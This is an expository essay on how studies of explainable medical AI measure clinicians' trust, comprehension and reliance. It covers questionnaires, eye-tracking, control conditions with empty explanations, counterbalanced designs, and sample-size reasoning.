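The ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* measured trust in very different ways. Researchers used scales with five, six, seven or ten points, and one team treated radiologists' confidence in their diagnoses as a sign of trust in the AI. Researchers therefore can't sensibly compare a one-point rise in one study with a one-point rise in another. Established questionnaires would help, provided researchers use each one only for what it measures.

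The System Usability Scale measures how easy people find a whole system to use. It has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The score runs from 0 to 100:

$$\mathrm{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}} (x_i - 1) + \sum_{i\ \text{even}} (5 - x_i)\right]$$

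Here $x_i$ is the rating of statement *i*. A radiologist who alternates between ratings of 4 and 2 earns three points for every statement, which makes 30 points and a score of 75. The score is not a percentage, and products average roughly 70, so 75 is only slightly above average.

Researchers have used the scale since the 1980s for many kinds of product, and people's answers to its statements agree well with one another. But it cannot separate the explanation from the rest of the software, so a slow image viewer would lower the score. Ud Din and colleagues cite a glaucoma study that used the scale as evidence about understanding. The scale does not measure understanding, because a doctor can find software easy to use and still misread its heatmaps.

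The best-known questionnaire about explanations themselves is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Metrics for Explainable AI* to measure how well people feel they understand an AI system after receiving an explanation. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped one that many found confusing. Answers to the statements were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum).

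The evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones is much weaker. Eight volunteers gave higher scores to the good explanations, but these were about everyday technology, such as cruise control, and none was medical. Hoffman and colleagues report an *F* value of 0.455 with a *p* value below 0.08, but that *F* value corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.5. The decimal point may be misplaced, since an *F* value of 4.55 would fit. Even with that correction, the result would not be statistically significant at the usual level.

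The scale's statements are about how a tool works in general, whereas a saliency map explains one answer about one scan. Researchers can use the scale after clinicians have seen many maps, but they would have to reword it to rate a single map. For one statement, users rate whether the explanation helps them judge when to trust the tool. Testing users on cases that include wrong AI answers would show whether it does.

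Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in the whole system, and at least two have confusingly similar names. Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation scale, published in 2019, has 19 statements covering six dimensions, including how competent and how predictable the system seems. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an expert checklist of how the scale was made, reports that Körber tested the scale's reliability and validity. It reports no test of whether the statements group together as intended, and notes that Körber added two of them after the analysis.

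Studies of trust in AI most often use a 12-statement questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust in Automation* (2025), which appears to describe this questionnaire, finds no test of reliability or validity in the original work. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, have since tested it on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted separate scales for trust and distrust better than the original single scale, which treated the two as opposites.

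A single average can therefore hide differences in how much clinicians trust and distrust a system. Suppose one radiologist rates all seven favourable and all five unfavourable statements 5 out of 7, because she trusts the AI with fractures but is wary of it with lung nodules. A colleague who has no strong feelings gives every statement a 3. After reversing the unfavourable ratings (5 becomes 3, and 3 becomes 5), their averages are 4.2 and 3.8, which are close even though she both trusts and distrusts the system more than he does.

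Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the trust questionnaires they use, and warn that an altered scale may no longer measure the same thing. For example, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German trust scale with one item missing. Scharowski and colleagues also advise against measuring trust with single questions or home-made questionnaires, which are rarely tested.

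That advice is right for measuring trust in a system, but less practical for individual cases. Participants are unlikely to answer 12 statements after each of 65 ultrasound images. A reasonable compromise is to ask one question after each image about confidence in the AI's answer, and to give the full questionnaire at the end.

Adding rating scales does not necessarily add evidence. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of trust, completeness, consistency and feasibility mostly rose and fell with satisfaction across 30 scenarios. A study that reports improvements on all five may therefore have measured a single general impression.

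### What clinicians report and what they do

In *Translating the machine* (2025), Wysocki, Mak and colleagues interviewed 27 clinicians about AI outputs for retinal scans. A review by Ud Din and colleagues reports that the clinicians' actual comprehension varied across six types of output, and that they often understood less than they thought. The review describes all 27 as ophthalmologists, but they were ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists, so the result doesn't show how well ophthalmologists judge their own understanding.

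Doctors' ratings of usefulness are also a poor guide to what they do with the AI's advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and a blood pressure drug for patients described on a screen. The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. Doctors who rated the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than those who didn't.

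The ratings could still be accurate despite this mismatch. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it gave her a reason to reject the dose. The study also had no agreed correct dose, so it could not show whether following the advice was a good decision.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the same team measured attention instead of adherence. Nineteen intensive care physicians treated a mannequin in a hospital simulation suite while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. The screen displayed a safe or unsafe recommendation with four explanations. Ud Din and colleagues call these saliency explanations, but none was a heatmap over a scan.

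The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how often they looked at it. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Fixations on each explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

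Eye movements are also hard to interpret, because a physician may look longer at a confusing explanation than at a clear one. With 19 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link between usefulness and attention.

Outcomes closer to patient care are easier to interpret. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation study, recorded whether physicians stopped unsafe recommendations and whether they referred the decision to someone else. Physicians stopped more of the unsafe recommendations than the safe ones, but they did not stop all the unsafe ones. Imaging researchers could similarly record whether a radiologist orders another scan or asks a colleague for a second reading.

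### Equal trust, different mistakes

Suppose researchers test two explanation designs on 100 chest X-rays, and the AI is right about 80 and wrong about 20. Because every question has only two possible answers, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", clinicians get a case right if they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
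| Wrong AI answers accepted | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right AI answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 78 | 84 |

Clinicians would rate designs A and B the same on a trust questionnaire, but they accept more than twice as many of the AI's errors when using A. With A, they accept 95% of the AI's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, so they can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. With B, they accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

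Rating each answer separately could have revealed this. Clinicians using A might give every answer a 4, while those using B might average 4.25 for right answers and 3 for wrong ones. Both sets would average 4.0. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* to test explanations of a model's uncertainty with medical experts. They considered "calibrated trust" improved when confidence rose for correct predictions and fell for incorrect ones.

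Overall accuracy alone can also mislead. If clinicians using B had accepted only 66 of the AI's 80 right answers, both designs would have produced 78 correct diagnoses, but with different mistakes. Clinicians using A would mostly have erred by accepting the AI's wrong answers, while those using B would more often have erred by rejecting its right ones. Which is worse depends on whether the mistakes are missed cancers or unnecessary scans.

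Which design is better also depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates in the table held, A would produce more correct diagnoses than B once the AI was right more than about 91% of the time. A study should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately, so that a hospital can apply them to its own AI's error rate. The rates might change, though, because clinicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

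### Testing explanations before asking clinicians

Clinicians can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so developers should test that first and drop explanations that fail before asking radiologists how much they like the rest. Le and colleagues found that developers of prototype models seldom do this.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose four criteria. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical AI, but their framework is not a requirement.

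- Consistency: does the explanation stay much the same when the image changes slightly?
- Plausibility: does it agree with what an expert would mark?
- Fidelity: does it match the model's internal workings?
- Usefulness: does it improve the user's performance?

They illustrated the first three with two heatmap methods and 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the heatmaps, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. A radiologist who saw one of those heatmaps could not have known that a slightly different exposure could move the colours.

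Lago and colleagues recommend checking plausibility once an explanation has proved consistent. Plausibility is worth measuring, but developers who rejected every implausible explanation would lose useful warnings, such as a heatmap over a chest drain, which may mean the model is relying on the drain rather than on signs of disease.

The fidelity test has to suit the type of explanation. Developers can test a saliency map by removing the highlighted regions or randomising the model's weights, and a concept explanation by painting over the named structure. An explanation that passes these tests may still not be useful, and only a study with clinicians can show whether it is.

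### Two controls and a random order

A study of explanations needs a control condition in which participants use the same AI without an explanation. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, included this control. Participants classified each of 18 photographs of faces unaided, then saw the photograph again with the AI's prediction. One group saw the prediction alone, and the other also saw saliency maps and scores for each region of the face. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the explanations or the extra tutorial about them.

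A second control should be an explanation with no useful information. People may respond well to any explanation because it seems helpful or makes the software look sophisticated. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with 189 people who were not recruited as clinicians. Participants had to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their state pension.

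The participants practised on ten cases and then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, one group received useful explanations, another received empty ones that added no new information, and a third received none. People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones. But the group given useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than the group given empty ones (*p* = 0.0025). Their advantage over the group given no explanations was less certain. They earned significantly larger bonuses (*p* = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (*p* = 0.073).

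Not every study has found people so easy to satisfy. Shymanski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw meaningful heatmaps differed significantly in confidence from those who saw meaningless ones. Radiologists might be even harder to satisfy with an empty explanation, but none of the imaging studies described here tested this.

An empty explanation used as a control must be uninformative without being misleading. If a heatmap highlighted the wrong lung, a bad result might only show that false information does harm. A better control would tint both lungs evenly on every X-ray. A text control could restate the answer, such as "The AI found features consistent with pneumonia". If radiologists rated either control as highly as a real explanation, their ratings would be no evidence that the real one had told them anything.

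Each clinician can try all three versions if the cases rotate between them. Nagendran and colleagues did this in the prescribing study, where every doctor worked under all four conditions but with different patients in each. For an imaging study with three sets of X-rays, the rotation could look like this:

| | X-rays 1–40 | X-rays 41–80 | X-rays 81–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | AI alone | AI with empty explanation | AI with real explanation |
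| Group 2 | AI with empty explanation | AI with real explanation | AI alone |
| Group 3 | AI with real explanation | AI alone | AI with empty explanation |

Every X-ray appears with every version, so an easy set can't favour one version, and no clinician sees the same X-ray twice. The researchers should also randomise the order in which each clinician reviews the three sets, to avoid the practice effects that complicated the gestational age study.

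Each set of cases needs some in which the AI is wrong. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, a 2021 study of antidepressant selection, showed every participant all combinations of recommendation (correct, incorrect or absent) and form of explanation. This made it possible to examine whether an explanation had a different effect when the advice was wrong.

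Researchers can simulate an AI that gives wrong answers, but a simulated AI has no real workings for an explanation to represent faithfully. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded such studies because real methods have limitations that hand-made explanations lack. A good compromise is to run a real model on many scans and show clinicians extra cases that it got wrong, with the explanations it produced. They will then see more errors than in normal practice, which may make them more suspicious than usual.

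### How many clinicians and how many cases

Suppose seven of ten radiologists prefer concept explanations to saliency maps. Ten is the median number of clinicians in the review, so this is a typical result. The exact 95% confidence interval contains every true share *p* that the result doesn't rule out. Its ends are the values of *p* that satisfy

$$P(X \ge 7 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 7 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

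where *X* is the number out of ten who prefer concepts. The interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Concepts might be the favourite of almost every radiologist, or about two-thirds might prefer saliency maps. If 70 of 100 radiologists preferred concepts, the interval would be about 60% to 79%, enough to show that most of them do.

Adding more scans to a study cannot make up for having few clinicians. Ten radiologists who each read 100 X-rays make 1,000 decisions, but the decisions are not independent, because a radiologist who is cautious on one X-ray tends to be cautious on the others. Clinicians also disagree about explanations. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, no pair of clinicians reached a weighted kappa of 0.4, the threshold for moderate agreement, in their ratings of any method.

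The cases in a study are also a sample of the cases that clinicians see in practice. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* showed surgeons five kinds of explanation in random order, which is good practice, but all five accompanied the same still frame from an operation, so the surgeons' ratings may depend on that frame. A saliency map that works well on that frame could be useless on one where blood hides the anatomy.

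A statistical model can treat both clinicians and cases as samples from larger populations. For the chance that clinician *i* diagnoses case *j* correctly, it could be

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + r_i + s_i x_{ij} + c_j$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the clinician saw an explanation with that case and 0 if not, and $\beta_1$ is the average effect of explanations. The term $r_i$ represents the clinician's skill, and $c_j$ represents how easy the case is. The term $s_i$ lets the effect vary between clinicians, so explanations can help some and harm others, as they seem to have done in the gestational age study. Leaving out these terms would usually make the average effect look more certain than it is.

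Researchers should use the same reasoning to choose the number of clinicians in advance. Suppose clinicians who see no explanation accept 60% of the AI's errors, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% among those who see one. If every decision were independent, each group would need to make about 170 decisions about wrong AI answers, which would take nine clinicians judging 20 such cases each.

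But decisions by the same clinician resemble one another. If stable differences between clinicians account for a tenth of the variation, the researchers must multiply the number of decisions by

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

That makes about 493 decisions, or 25 clinicians per group instead of nine. Differences between cases would raise the number, although having each clinician try every version could lower it.

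Few imaging studies seem to both assign participants randomly to separate groups and calculate the sample size in advance. Ud Din and colleagues found only one that did, the GANterfactual experiment. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a study of diabetic eye disease, included six ophthalmologists and had no formal sample size calculation. Three of the six also co-wrote the study, so they had a stake in the result and may have known the explanations unusually well.

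### Reporting five outcomes separately

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 user studies in health care and argue that researchers should choose what to measure based on the system and its users. For example, an explanation meant for developers might not need a test of diagnostic accuracy. Studies of clinicians who read scans usually need to measure five outcomes, and a good result on one is no substitute for measuring another.

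| Outcome | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Preference | Each clinician's ranking after using every version |
| Comprehension | How well clinicians predict the AI's answers on new scans, or identify what drove an answer |
| Trust | Trust and distrust in the system as separate scores, plus confidence in each answer |
| Reliance | How often clinicians accept right and wrong AI answers, as two separate rates |
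| Accuracy | Final diagnoses compared with a reference such as a biopsy or later scans |

Combining these measures into a single score would hide conflicts between them, such as the one between preference and reliance in the chest X-ray experiment with written explanations.

Measuring reliance requires a record of what the clinician would have decided alone. Researchers can get one by asking for a diagnosis before revealing the AI's answer, but this may make clinicians less likely to accept the AI's errors. Collecting unaided answers in an earlier session, as Nicolson and colleagues did, avoids asking right before the AI's answer appears but adds random variation. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the simplest method is to compare acceptance rates between the versions, which requires no unaided reading.

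If the software is close to clinical use, the same study should also measure usability. Researchers can use the System Usability Scale to compare the full software with and without explanations. The software can also log how long each reading takes and how often clinicians open an optional explanation, since an explanation that improves accuracy in an experiment won't help on a ward if nobody opens it.

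Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time, so it is unknown whether clinicians learn when to rely on an AI, tire of its explanations or lose some of their own skill. A hospital could find out by repeating the test with new X-rays after six months of normal use. If clinicians reported the same trust in the AI but accepted more of its errors, the questionnaire alone would not show the change.
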